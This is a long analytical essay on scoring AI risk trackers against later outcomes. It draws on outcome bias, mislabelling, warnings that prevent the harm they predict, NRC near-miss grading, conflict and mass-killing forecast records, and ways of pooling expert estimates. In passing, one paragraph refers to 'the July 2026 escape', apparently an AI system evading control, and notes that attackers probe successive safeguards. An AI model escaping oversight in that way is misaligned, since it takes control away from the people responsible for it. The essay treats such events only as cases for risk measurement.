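*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to set aside an ending they know. A labelling panel has a similar task, so the bias is worth guarding against, but Fischhoff's 10.8 points are unsuitable as a correction factor.

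Outcomes also affect judgement when everyone knows the probabilities. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Of the eight students the researchers asked, seven said outcomes should not count, but their ratings still showed the bias.

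People judging a medical decision might suspect that a failed operation hints at a hidden mistake. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where nothing could be hidden. Choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 scored 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gambler won, and −6.5 if the gambler lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the original medical experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

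A panel that knows the outcomes will therefore tend to call releases that caused no harm safe and harmful ones reckless. Its verdicts then duplicate the realised-harm label and leave out the near misses, which were the reason for having a panel.

Hiding the outcome, however, also hides evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision when the judge knows little about what the decision maker knew. Fischhoff makes a similar point about recurring events, where each new result can properly change a judge's estimate. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to label each case from a file of what people knew at the time, then learn the outcome and say whether they would change the label. The difference between the two sets of labels shows how much the outcome influenced the reviewers. Reviewers will recognize famous cases whatever the file leaves out, so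 for these the best protection is to write the criteria before the event.

Reviewers should not see the tracker's readings at any stage. A reviewer who is unsure about a case might lean towards the published reading, which would make the tracker seem more accurate than it is.

### What a few wrong labels do to a score

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and when danger is rare, a few mistakes can badly distort an indicator's score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases were truly dangerous. If reviewers find nine of these but also label 10 harmless cases dangerous, more than half of the cases they label dangerous are harmless.

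| | Labelled dangerous | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Truly harmless | 10 | 980 | 990 |
| Total | 19 | 981 | 1,000 |

The reviewers are right in 98.9% of cases. A perfect indicator would raise an alarm for the 10 truly dangerous cases and no others. But the reviewers label 19 cases dangerous, and the indicator raises an alarm for only nine of those, so its sensitivity appears to be 47%. Its precision appears to be 90%, because one of its ten correct alarms is counted as false.

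Nearly all of the drop in the perfect indicator's apparent sensitivity comes from the 10 harmless cases wrongly labelled "dangerous". They are only about 1% of the harmless cases, but they outnumber the correct "dangerous" labels. If 300 of the 1,000 cases were truly dangerous and the reviewers had the same error rates, they would correctly label 270 cases "dangerous" and wrongly give seven harmless cases that label. The perfect indicator's apparent sensitivity would then be 97%.

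An indicator that shares the reviewers' mistakes scores higher than the perfect one. If it raised alarms for exactly the 19 cases that the reviewers labelled dangerous, it would score 100% on both measures, even though it missed a real danger and more than half its alarms were false. This could easily happen if the indicator and the reviewers relied on the same news reports, or if the reviewers had seen the indicator's readings.

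The easiest remedy is a second, independent review of every case labelled dangerous, since there are only 19. If that review removed nine of the ten wrong labels and kept all the correct ones, the perfect indicator's apparent sensitivity would rise to 90%. The dangerous case that was missed is much harder to find, because a random check of 100 of the 981 cases labelled harmless would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

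### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

People issue warnings so that others will act, and if the action succeeds, the harm that would have shown the warning was right never happens. The tracker from the previous section raised 107 alarms, eight of them correct, and missed two dangerous cases. Suppose its users respond to every alarm and prevent the harm in six of the eight dangerous cases it flagged. If only cases where harm occurred are counted as dangerous, the tracker now has two hits and two misses. Its sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% and its precision from 7.5% to 1.9%. If the users had prevented all eight harms, both figures would be zero.

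The best-known case is the year-2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900, and in the 1990s experts warned of failures in banking, electricity and transport. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. There were few serious failures on 1 January 2000, but that alone doesn't show whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was little danger to begin with.

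Sceptics have pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea, which made far less effort to fix the year 2000 computer bug, also had few serious failures. Comparing places that acted with places that did little provides the right kind of evidence, but this comparison is imperfect. A country that did little itself could still use software that suppliers had repaired for customers elsewhere, and some countries may have depended less on old programs.

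Testing gives more direct evidence. Anyone could run an unrepaired copy of a program with its clock set forward. Such tests showed that the fault was real in many programs, but not whether the failures would have spread into a disaster or whether engineers could have fixed them cheaply as they appeared. The warning may have been right about the fault and wrong about its consequences, and a single label of "true" or "false" would not record that difference.

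The ozone layer is an easier case because scientists could measure a step between the cause and the harm. According to AI Impacts, scientists had predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in industry, would deplete the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. They recorded a decline at one site in Antarctica, and aircraft measurements then showed that the loss was widespread and associated with CFCs. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out. The treaty prevented much of the later harm, but by then the measurements had confirmed the prediction.

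The same kinds of evidence could help distinguish a false AI alarm from a successful one. Researchers can run a model without its safeguards in a sealed environment, the equivalent of setting the clock forward. They can also compare developers who acted on a warning with developers of similar models who did not. If an alarm automatically triggers safeguards, they can compare systems just above the alarm level with systems just below it. The two groups should be almost equally dangerous, so more harm in the group without safeguards would suggest that the safeguards worked. That comparison needs many cases near the alarm level, so it is practical for fraud but not for catastrophe.

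Cases with none of this evidence are best labelled "undetermined". The tracker's publishers can then calculate its score twice, counting these cases first as dangerous and then as harmless. If the two scores are far apart, there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether the tracker works.

### How nuclear regulators grade near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded near misses since soon after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) explains that a review committee had called for such analysis in 1978, the year before the accident. The programme looks for precursors, events that could have led to core damage in a reactor, and estimates how likely that damage was.

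Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC. Reviewers discard about 85% of the reports using fixed criteria, and analysts study the rest with a computer model of the plant. They set the equipment that broke as failed in the model, keep normal failure rates for everything else, and calculate the probability that the remaining protections would fail too. If the event began with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was broken for a time but no disturbance occurred, the analysts calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period.

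Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. The other generator fails to start once in 50 attempts, and if it fails, the crew fails to restore power in time once in 20 attempts. The conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. With both generators available and failing independently, it would have been 1 in 50,000. For a real event of this type, at the Catawba plant in 1996, the estimate was 2 in 1,000.

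NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets out the cut-offs:

| Probability of core damage | Classification |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 or more | precursor |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | important precursor |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | significant precursor, reported to Congress |

The lowest cut-off for events that begin with a disturbance is higher at some plants, so an event there can be excluded even when a less risky one elsewhere counts as a precursor. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant, at 4 in a million, but excludes a transformer fire at Waterford, at 6 in a million, because Waterford's cut-off is 18 in a million.

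The method gives regulators something to count when there are no accidents. Hunter reports 74 precursors over the decade from 2015, including ten in 2024, nine of which came from that year's 165 event reports. But a plain count would mislead, because two important precursors made up about 65% of the decade's total risk from precursors. A tracker that had warned of the other 72 and missed those two would have a sensitivity of 97%, but would have missed most of that risk.

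Some of the highest grades went to events in which the core was never damaged. In 2002 the NRC learned that the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had deteriorated and that parts of the emergency cooling system might not have worked. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000, but a label based on actual harm would group Davis-Besse with the harmless plants.

The grade still comes from a model and depends partly on judgement. When a hurricane cut the power to the St. Lucie plant in 1979, the reactor was already shut down, so the analysts had to assume a 75% chance that the same event could have happened while it was running. If the plant model omits a way for the reactor to fail, the grade omits it too. An indicator built from the same model would have the same gap, so it would appear to be right when checked against the grade.

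Only parts of such a causal model exist for AI. The NRC's method requires a list of the ways an accident can happen, a failure rate for each protection, and a design that stays much the same for years. The quantitative AI risk models described earlier break a few scenarios into steps, but most of their figures come from expert estimates or test scores rather than long operating records. Unlike an equipment failure, an attacker who meets one safeguard may also look for a way around the next. A figure such as "4 in a million" for an AI near miss would therefore look far more precise than it was.

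After an event like the July 2026 escape, reviewers could give a rougher grade by listing the safeguards that still stood between what happened and serious harm, and asking whether one failure could have removed several of them. Five safeguards that all depend on the same monitoring software should count as closer to one safeguard than to five. A tracker's publishers could use these grades to test whether higher readings came before closer calls, but not whether the tracker's probabilities were right.

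### Settling a question by a later vote

Some questions can't be settled by measurement, so forecasters agree in advance to let a panel decide. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they perform. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists could still disagree about whether a given system meets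 this standard, but their vote would produce a definite answer.

The median expert's 80% is the probability that a majority of the panel will vote that AGI exists, which could differ from the probability that it does. The panel may be slow to recognise a new ability, or recognise one that isn't there, and its membership may change over the decades.

Readers, and even survey designers, can easily lose sight of this, as shown by an earlier LEAP question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal showed, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. A footnote had described a third question, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

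These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a person believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The person also thinks that the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

The best forecast of the vote share also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the same person expects 90% of panellists to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it is not. Under squared error, the best forecast is the average of the two weighted by their probabilities, again 36%. Under absolute error, it is 20%, the share in the more likely case. Neither forecast equals the 23% probability the person gives to rapid progress.

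The institute corrected the wording, so the report now describes the 23% as a share of panellists. The correction does not fix the answers, because nobody knows which question each respondent had in mind. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. The institute's researchers replied that a direct question about progress could not be scored, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also said the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but considers this question one of its few about AI progress in general.

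Both sides have a point, and titotal's proposed remedy addresses both concerns. Each expert would give a direct probability of rapid progress and, separately, a forecast of the panel's vote. The first answer records what the expert believes, and the second can be scored against the panel's actual vote. A tracker that uses a panel verdict as its outcome label could likewise publish both the probability that a system is dangerous and the probability that reviewers will later call it dangerous.

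The people who vote on an outcome should preferably not be the ones who forecast it. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Panellists who vote on a question they forecast may misremember their forecasts in the same way, and they also have a reason to vote for the answer that proves them right.

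## How instability and conflict forecasts did against later events

Forecasters of civil war, coups and mass killing can score their warnings against decades of recorded events. Analysts have to decide what counts as a civil war, but they can apply one definition to every country and year. The field's best-known model did very well in its developers' own test but relatively poorly when other researchers tested it on more recent years.

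### A four-variable model of instability

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues describe the model they built for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. The model ranks countries by their risk of instability two years ahead. They define instability as a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, an "adverse regime change" such as a sharp turn from democracy to authoritarian rule, or a state's campaign to destroy an ethnic or political group. They counted 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, treating events in the same country less than five years apart as one episode. An episode began in about 1.9% of country-years (a country-year is one country in one year).

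They tried a large number of possible predictors and kept four:

| Variable | Comparison | Odds of instability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 |
| Conflict nearby | armed conflict in four or more bordering states, against fewer | 22 |
| Infant mortality | high (75th percentile), against low (25th) | 6.6 |
| Discrimination by the state | severe against at least one minority, against none that severe | 1.9 |

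Factionalism means polarised, uncompromising competition between blocs pursuing their own interests. Some of the multipliers are very uncertain. The one for nearby conflict has a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 142. Oil exports, inequality and ethnic diversity, which other scholars had linked to conflict, added nothing significant once the model included these four variables. Neural networks, which can fit far more complicated patterns, did not predict substantially better.

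Because onsets are rare, the researchers used a design from medicine that compares patients who have a rare disease with similar people who don't. For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, they randomly picked three countries in the region that had stayed stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared conditions in all four countries in 1967. Matching by region prevents a model from scoring well just because some regions are less stable than others. The sample had 117 usable onsets and 351 stable controls.

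In this sample the model flagged 80.3% of the onsets and wrongly flagged 18.2% of the controls. About 59% of its alarms were correct, but that precision depends on the sample's design, in which one case in four was an onset. At the real base rate of 1.9%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%. For the same reason, the model's ranking would do worse if applied to the whole world than it did in the sample, where instability followed in 87% of the country-years it placed in the top tenth of risk.

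The researchers then tested the model worldwide. They imagined an analyst in 1994 who estimates the model's weights from data up to that year, ranks every eligible country by its 1993 data, and forecasts 1995. Each year the analyst adds the new data, re-estimates the weights, and forecasts the next year, ending with 2004. The researchers excluded countries with ongoing instability, since no new instability could begin there. A ranking in the top fifth counted as an alarm.

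| 1995–2004 | Instability began | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Other four fifths | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model predicted 18 of 21 onsets, a sensitivity of 85.7%. Its precision was 7.2%, close to what the matched sample implies once the base rate is corrected. Even in the top tenth of country-years by predicted risk, which contained 14 of the onsets, instability began in only about 11%. The alarms were still very informative, because instability was about 24 times as frequent in the top fifth as in the rest.

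Some of the false alarms may have been correct warnings that came early. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Scoring forecasts against a single year counts most of those early warnings as errors. This is fair if the user must decide where to send mediators next year, but too harsh if the user can keep precautions in place for a decade.

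The year-by-year test was also less independent than it looks. Each forecast's weights came only from earlier data, but the researchers had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, including 200 country-years from the test decade. Only four of the 21 onsets were new to the researchers, who found them while updating their records. Three of the four were in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 19% to 99%.

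Hindsight may also have affected factionalism, the model's most powerful variable, because people code it by reading about a country's politics. A coder who knows that a country later collapsed may see its earlier politics as more factional than a coder would have at the time. The political scientist James Vreeland raised a separate objection, that the coding takes low-level violence into account, so the model partly predicts violence from violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of protest and violence to the model. If factionalism had merely stood in for unrest, its effect should have shrunk, but it barely changed. This answers Vreeland's objection but doesn't rule out hindsight in the coding.

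### The same model in later years

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, reassessed the same model and found that it predicted relatively poorly in more recent years. They found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 do not account for the decline, even though the uprisings broke out in autocracies and full autocracy is one of the safest types of regime in the model. They also found similar problems in two other models, one of non-violent uprisings and one of armed conflict, so the problem was not limited to the Task Force's variables.

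Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model's predictive power varied a good deal over the decades and peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate it. Fitting the model too closely to known outcomes is probably part of the reason, since data from that decade informed the choice of variables. It can't be the whole reason, because data from earlier decades also informed that choice, and the model did less well there. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

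Re-estimating the model every year, as the imagined analyst did, only partly protects against such change. It can lower the weight on factionalism if factional democracies become more stable, but it can't add a variable that nobody thought to include. It is also slow, because with two or three onsets a year, new data take several years to outweigh the old. Until then, users receive forecasts that reflect earlier conditions.

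A government that read the original study in 2010 had good reason to expect the model to predict more than four in five onsets. The back-test was careful by the standards of the field, with yearly forecasts over a full decade of cases, but it still overstated how well the model would do in more recent years.

### How a fragility index ranked the Arab states

The Fragile States Index, published by the US non-profit Fund for Peace, is closer in form to the composite indices that track AI. It adds up scores for 12 kinds of pressure on a state, such as group grievance and economic decline, and ranks countries from most to least fragile. In the 2010 edition, the last before the Arab Spring uprisings, Egypt and Syria ranked around 50th out of 177 countries, and Libya and Tunisia ranked below 100th. A warning for the most fragile fifth, about 35 countries, would have missed all four.

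How many of these four cases were errors depends on what the index should predict. It measures how fragile a state is and does not estimate the probability of revolt. A few hundred people died in Tunisia's uprising, which led to free elections. Under the Task Force's definitions, a transition to democracy with fewer than 1,000 deaths is not instability, so Tunisia's low ranking could count as correct. Libya and Syria fell into civil war and are misses under almost any definition.

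Four countries chosen because they had uprisings also can't show how good the index is overall. They provide no evidence about false alarms, and little about sensitivity, because instability began elsewhere in those years too. They do illustrate how adding up 12 scores can let strength in several areas hide a fatal weakness in one. Libya had a functioning state and a relatively high income, which lowered its total, but neither prevented a civil war once the regime's opponents took up arms.

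### Warnings of mass killing

The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, forecasts the onset of mass killing within two years. The events it forecasts are rarer than the Task Force's, and it is unusually frank in listing its errors. In 2020 it applied the model it was then using to each year since 1994, producing 4,169 country-year estimates that it could compare with 33 onsets.

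Of the 33 onsets, 21 (64%) occurred in countries ranked among the 30 highest-risk that year. Counting every country with an estimated risk of 4% or more as high-risk would have caught 71% of onsets, with about 20 false alarms for each onset. The Task Force model raised about 13 false alarms per onset in its best decade.

Three of the 12 misses, Somalia in 2007 and Syria in 2011 and 2012, had no score because data on some of the model's risk factors were missing. Scores were missing for about 3.5% of the project's country-years but 9% of the onsets. Three cases are too few to prove that scores are missing more often for onsets, but such a pattern would be easy to explain, since governments at war or close to it are less able to collect statistics and have less reason to publish them. Readers can easily take a missing score to mean "no alarm" when it may be a small warning in itself. The project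 was right to count the three cases as misses, because a user in 2011 received no warning about Syria. Leaving them out would have raised the top-30 list's sensitivity to 70%.

A long false alarm is harder to judge. The model put Sierra Leone's risk above 10% from 1994 to 2003, and at times as high as 25%, but no new mass killing began. The project points out that no new mass killing was always the most likely outcome. Ten years contain five separate two-year periods. If the risk in each is 10%, the chance of no onset in all five is 59%, and at 15% it is still 44%. One country's record therefore can't refute such a forecast, and its calibration has to be checked across many countries.

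Across all countries, the model's estimates seem to have been somewhat too high. They averaged about 3% for country-years without an onset in the next two years, which make up nearly all the data. But there were only 33 onsets in 4,169 country-years, a rate of 0.8% a year, or about 1.6% over two years. So the model may have been better at ranking countries by risk than at estimating the size of their risk.

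Other choices in the back-test also favoured the model. The project started the test period in 1994 because it wanted fairly stable conditions, and the end of the Cold War had brought an unusual wave of mass killings. That is reasonable for judging forecasts in ordinary years, but it excludes the kind of upheaval in which a warning matters most. The model also uses past mass killing as one of its strongest predictors, and 55% of the onsets happened where other mass killing was already under way, as when the Taliban began killing political opponents in Afghanistan in 1996. The natural benchmark would be a plain list of countries with current or recent mass killing, but the project's analysis does not report how many of the 33 onsets such a list would have covered.

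The project addresses the decay that Bowlsby and colleagues found by reselecting the most useful of about 30 candidate risk factors each year, so the variables can change along with their weights. Its AUROC was 0.85 overall and varied between 0.75 and 0.95 over the period, with no lasting decline. However, each value in that range is based on only a handful of onsets, and the people who chose the method and the candidate factors already knew how the period had turned out.

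The record of live forecasts is much shorter. The project published its first forecast in 2015, and by 2020 it had recorded three new onsets: Ethiopia in 2015, and Myanmar and the Philippines in 2016. Two of the three were in the top 30. A list of 30 countries drawn at random from 160 would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of skill. The project also changed its model substantially in 2017 and had to drop two risk factors in 2020 because some data were no longer available, so its early forecasts are weaker evidence about the later model. It still publishes every year, and the 2025–26 edition ranks more than 160 countries and again treats the top 30 as high-risk, according to the Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*.

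### Contests on events that had not happened yet

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), based at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), has twice tested live conflict forecasts from many teams working on the same task.

In the first contest, teams had until September 2020 to forecast how deaths in armed conflict in Africa would change in each month from October 2020 to March 2021. They made forecasts for whole countries and for small map squares, and also submitted forecasts for 2017–2019 as a back-test. A scoring committee independent of both organisers and teams judged the entries, as Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022) describe in *United they stand*. The organisers have given two accounts of the outcome. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, stress that models could predict changes better than a baseline.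 Hegre and colleagues, looking back three years later, write that most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. The two statements are compatible, because some entries did beat the no-change forecast. The second is more useful to a buyer of forecasts, because a team chosen at random would probably have done worse than that forecast.

The entries failed mainly in places that had been peaceful, where a warning would have been most useful. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict there. Models that captured how conflict recurs over time and clusters in space did well, sometimes with very few other variables, so much of the skill in this field comes from knowing where there is already fighting.

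The organisers also averaged the entries into one combined forecast, which did significantly better than the average entry. Averaging guarantees some of that gain when the score is squared error. If deaths don't change and two teams forecast rises of 4 and 10, their squared errors are 16 and 100, an average of 58, while the combined forecast of 7 has a squared error of 49. Beating the no-change forecast is therefore a better test than beating the average entry.

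For the second contest, in 2023/24, the organisers asked for probability distributions instead of single numbers. Hegre and colleagues explain why with two forecasts that both average 1.2 deaths. One gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The other gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. (The published example has one death in the second forecast, but that would make its average 0.6.) The two forecasts would look identical as single numbers, but the first describes a place that is almost certainly quiet with a small chance of a massacre, and the second describes a place with steady, minor violence. An aid agency that prepares whenever the chance of 100 or more deaths exceeds half a percent would act on the first forecast but not the second.

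Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. For the live test, they forecast July 2024 to June 2025 and could use data only up to April 2024. They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. The committee planned to give the six earlier years together roughly the same weight as the live year. This was a compromise, because the outcomes for the earlier years were already public when the teams submitted, but a single live year gives very little data.

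The organisers' benchmarks show how much one year can mislead. The table gives each benchmark's average continuous ranked probability score, the contest's main measure of error, per country and month. Lower is better. A forecast of zero deaths has an error equal to the average number of deaths, so the second column also shows how violent each year was.

| Year | Always zero | Repeat the last known month | Use the past 12 months as the range |
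|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |

Judged on 2019 alone, repeating the last known month cuts the error by more than half compared with always forecasting zero. In 2023 the same rule did almost 13 times worse than zero, because it projected the very high death tolls of October 2022 onto every month of a calmer year. Its average error over the first five years is lower than that of the zero forecast, but adding the sixth year makes it by far the worst rule in the table. Using the range from the past 12 months, which the organisers call Conflictology, is safer because one terrible month is only one of 12 possibilities. Conflictology has the best average over the six years, although it did worse than a forecast of zero in 2022.

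*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the strongest entries. It forecasts deaths in 13,110 map squares across Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 kilometres across near the equator. Fewer than 0.4% of these squares see any deaths in an average month, so the entry uses one model to estimate the probability that anyone will die in a square and a second, trained only on squares with deaths, to estimate how many. If the first model estimates a 3% probability, the forecast consists of 970 zeros and 30 values drawn from the second model. The team fixed the models' settings with data up to October 2017, before the first test year, which removes one common way for hindsight to influence a forecast.

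In the back-test, their main model beat the best simple benchmark on the main score in all six years, by 10% in 2018 but by less than 1% in 2021 and 2022. The team argue that the model's advantage is larger than such margins suggest, because nearly all squares are peaceful and any sensible forecast gets those right. In simulations that varied the accuracy of the forecasts, they found that small differences in score probably reflect sizeable differences in quality. They also compared ranks country by country, and their models ranked below some of the benchmarks where there was no violence but clearly won where there was.

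The second comparison deserves some caution because it selects cases by their outcome. A forecaster who exaggerated the danger everywhere would also do well if judged only on places where violence occurred. The score for all squares together protects against this, so the small overall gain matters even though it is less impressive.

Their results also show that a raw error score is a poor measure of a forecaster's skill. Across the six years, their main model's error rose and fell almost exactly with the number of deaths, with a correlation of 0.99998 out of a possible 1. A tracker's average error may therefore double or halve because the level of violence changed, even if the tracker is as good as before.

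The models were better at predicting where people would die than when. One typical miss was a square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where more than 99% of the forecast values were zero but a significant number of people died. The typical false alarm was a square that fighting never reached, although it was close to a real conflict.

By February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast year of the live test, PRIO reported that a simple benchmark, Conflictology, led the rankings for both countries and map squares. The organisers had added it on the committee's advice after the contest began, so it did not officially count as a benchmark to beat. One team had independently built its entry on the same idea. For the full year, Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models came first among all contributions for map squares. This does not establish that they beat Conflictology,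 which was the organisers' benchmark and not a contribution.

That result is less discouraging than it sounds, because Conflictology is itself a probability distribution, and in most years of the back-test it did much better than forecasting zero. The contest suggests that a simple summary of the recent past provides much of the accuracy forecasters can achieve this far ahead, and that elaborate models add a little where there is already violence.

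Almost nobody can say whether the forecasts prevent any deaths. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the system's funders, states that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts but rarely tell the researchers how, because the subject is politically sensitive. If a government acted on a warning and violence did not break out, the forecast would count as a false alarm, and the forecasters might never learn that the government had acted. A project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization may be easier to evaluate. It aims to build the forecasts into a fixed protocol for decisions, as far as that is feasible, which would at least leave a record of which forecasts led to action.

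### When a model and an expert disagree

Few users of these forecasts rely on a model alone. The Early Warning Project calls its ranking a starting point for discussion, with closer study of individual countries to follow. That closer study will eventually contradict the ranking. Jack Goldstone, the Task Force study's first author, has advised analysts to rely on a statistical forecast and a qualitative assessment when they agree, and to look for the conditions that explain the difference when they don't.

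This is better than always favoring the model or always favoring the expert, because each has typical blind spots. The Task Force model doesn't include information about a president's failing health or a mutiny last week. An expert on one country may find its troubles alarming without knowing how many other countries have had the same troubles and stayed stable.

An expert's disagreement with a model is useful if the expert knows something that the model's variables leave out. Suppose a model puts a country's risk at 3% and an expert thinks it is much higher. If the expert is worried about high infant mortality and a divided parliament, both of which the model already counts, the estimate should stay at 3%. If the expert has learned that army units are refusing orders, and such refusals are ten times as common before an onset as at other times, the odds rise from 3:97 to 30:97, and the risk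 rises to about 24%. The factor of ten is a judgement, but stating it lets others dispute it and later check it against other mutinies.

Goldstone's advice can also be misused. Analysts who look for reasons only when they dislike the model's answer will end up with their own opinion and only the appearance of statistical support. The remedy is to record the model's figure, the expert's figure and the final figure before the outcome is known, and then score all three. Only cases where the model and the expert disagree can show which is better, and with two or three onsets a year worldwide, the comparison could take many years.

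Agreement between a model and an expert is weaker evidence than it seems if both rely on the same information. The Task Force model relies heavily on factionalism, which is a human judgement about a country's politics. An expert who has read the same reports as the people who made that judgement will often reach the same conclusion, and the two should then count as little more than one opinion. The same is true if the expert saw the model's ranking first.

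### What carries over to AI

Some of these lessons can be applied before any AI catastrophe happens. An AI tracker should have to outperform a rule as simple as Conflictology, such as using the range of the past year's incident counts as the forecast. Its publishers should count a system they could not assess as a gap in coverage, never as a safe system, because a developer that stops releasing test results resembles a state that stops releasing statistics. Users should expect most alarms to be false even if the tracker is good, since more than nine in ten of the Task Force model's alarms were false in its best decade.

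The success rates and much of the method don't carry over to AI risk indicators. The Task Force had 117 onsets for choosing its variables, and the Early Warning Project had 33 for scoring its forecasts, but an AI tracker has only proxy outcomes.

Conflict researchers also study countries, which usually last for decades. Kenya was recognisably the same country in 1990 and 2000, has an infant mortality rate for both years, and can be compared with its neighbours at any time. An AI model may be on the market for less time than the Task Force's two-year forecast horizon. Its developer can change its safeguards or connect it to new tools without changing its name, and one model may run inside thousands of products. Following developers instead of models would give researchers a more stable unit and let them compare companies in the same months. But there are only a handful of leading developers,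 whereas the Task Force had about 160 countries.

The most serious difference between forecasting conflict and forecasting AI catastrophe is that AI catastrophe has no history. Conflict models are accurate largely because violence returns to places where it happened before, and they do worst on first outbreaks in peaceful countries. A first AI catastrophe would be most like those first outbreaks, which even sophisticated models missed. The headline scores of conflict forecasting are therefore, if anything, too optimistic a guide to what an AI tracker could achieve.

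AI trackers also have less time to collect evidence. It took ten years to collect the 21 onsets that made the Task Force model look reliable, and its performance then declined. AI systems and their uses change much faster than political regimes. If the link between an indicator and real danger lasts only two or three years, and serious events happen once or twice a year, the link will have changed before anyone has enough cases to measure it.

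## Combining expert judgements, and how AI panels have scored

No one can compute a base rate for AI catastrophe from past cases, so many estimates of its probability come from panels of experts. The experts often disagree by a factor of a hundred or more, and the panel's organisers have to combine their answers into one figure. They can choose from several formulas, and the choice can change the figure 35-fold.

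### One panel, four readings

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

The simplest way to combine the estimates is to take their mean, which is 5.3%. The expert who said 20% accounts for 4 of those 5.3 percentage points. The median, or middle estimate, is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the highest estimate had been 90%.

The geometric mean of odds uses every estimate but gives high ones less influence. Converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), turns the five estimates into 0.0010, 0.0030, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.25. The fifth root of their product is 0.0132, which converts back to a probability of 1.3%. This is equivalent to averaging the natural logarithms of the odds (the log-odds), which here average −4.33.

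Extremising moves a combined forecast further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds, which are zero at 50%, by a number above 1. With a factor of 1.5, the panel's log-odds go from −4.33 to −6.49, a probability of 0.15%.

| Method | Reading | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3% | 19 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 77 |
| Median | 1% | 100 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.5 | 0.15% | 660 |

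If safeguards cost 2% of the loss they would prevent, the cost rule sets the alarm level at 2%. The mean then counts as an alarm, and the other three readings do not. Organisers who choose the formula after seeing the answers can therefore decide whether there is an alarm.

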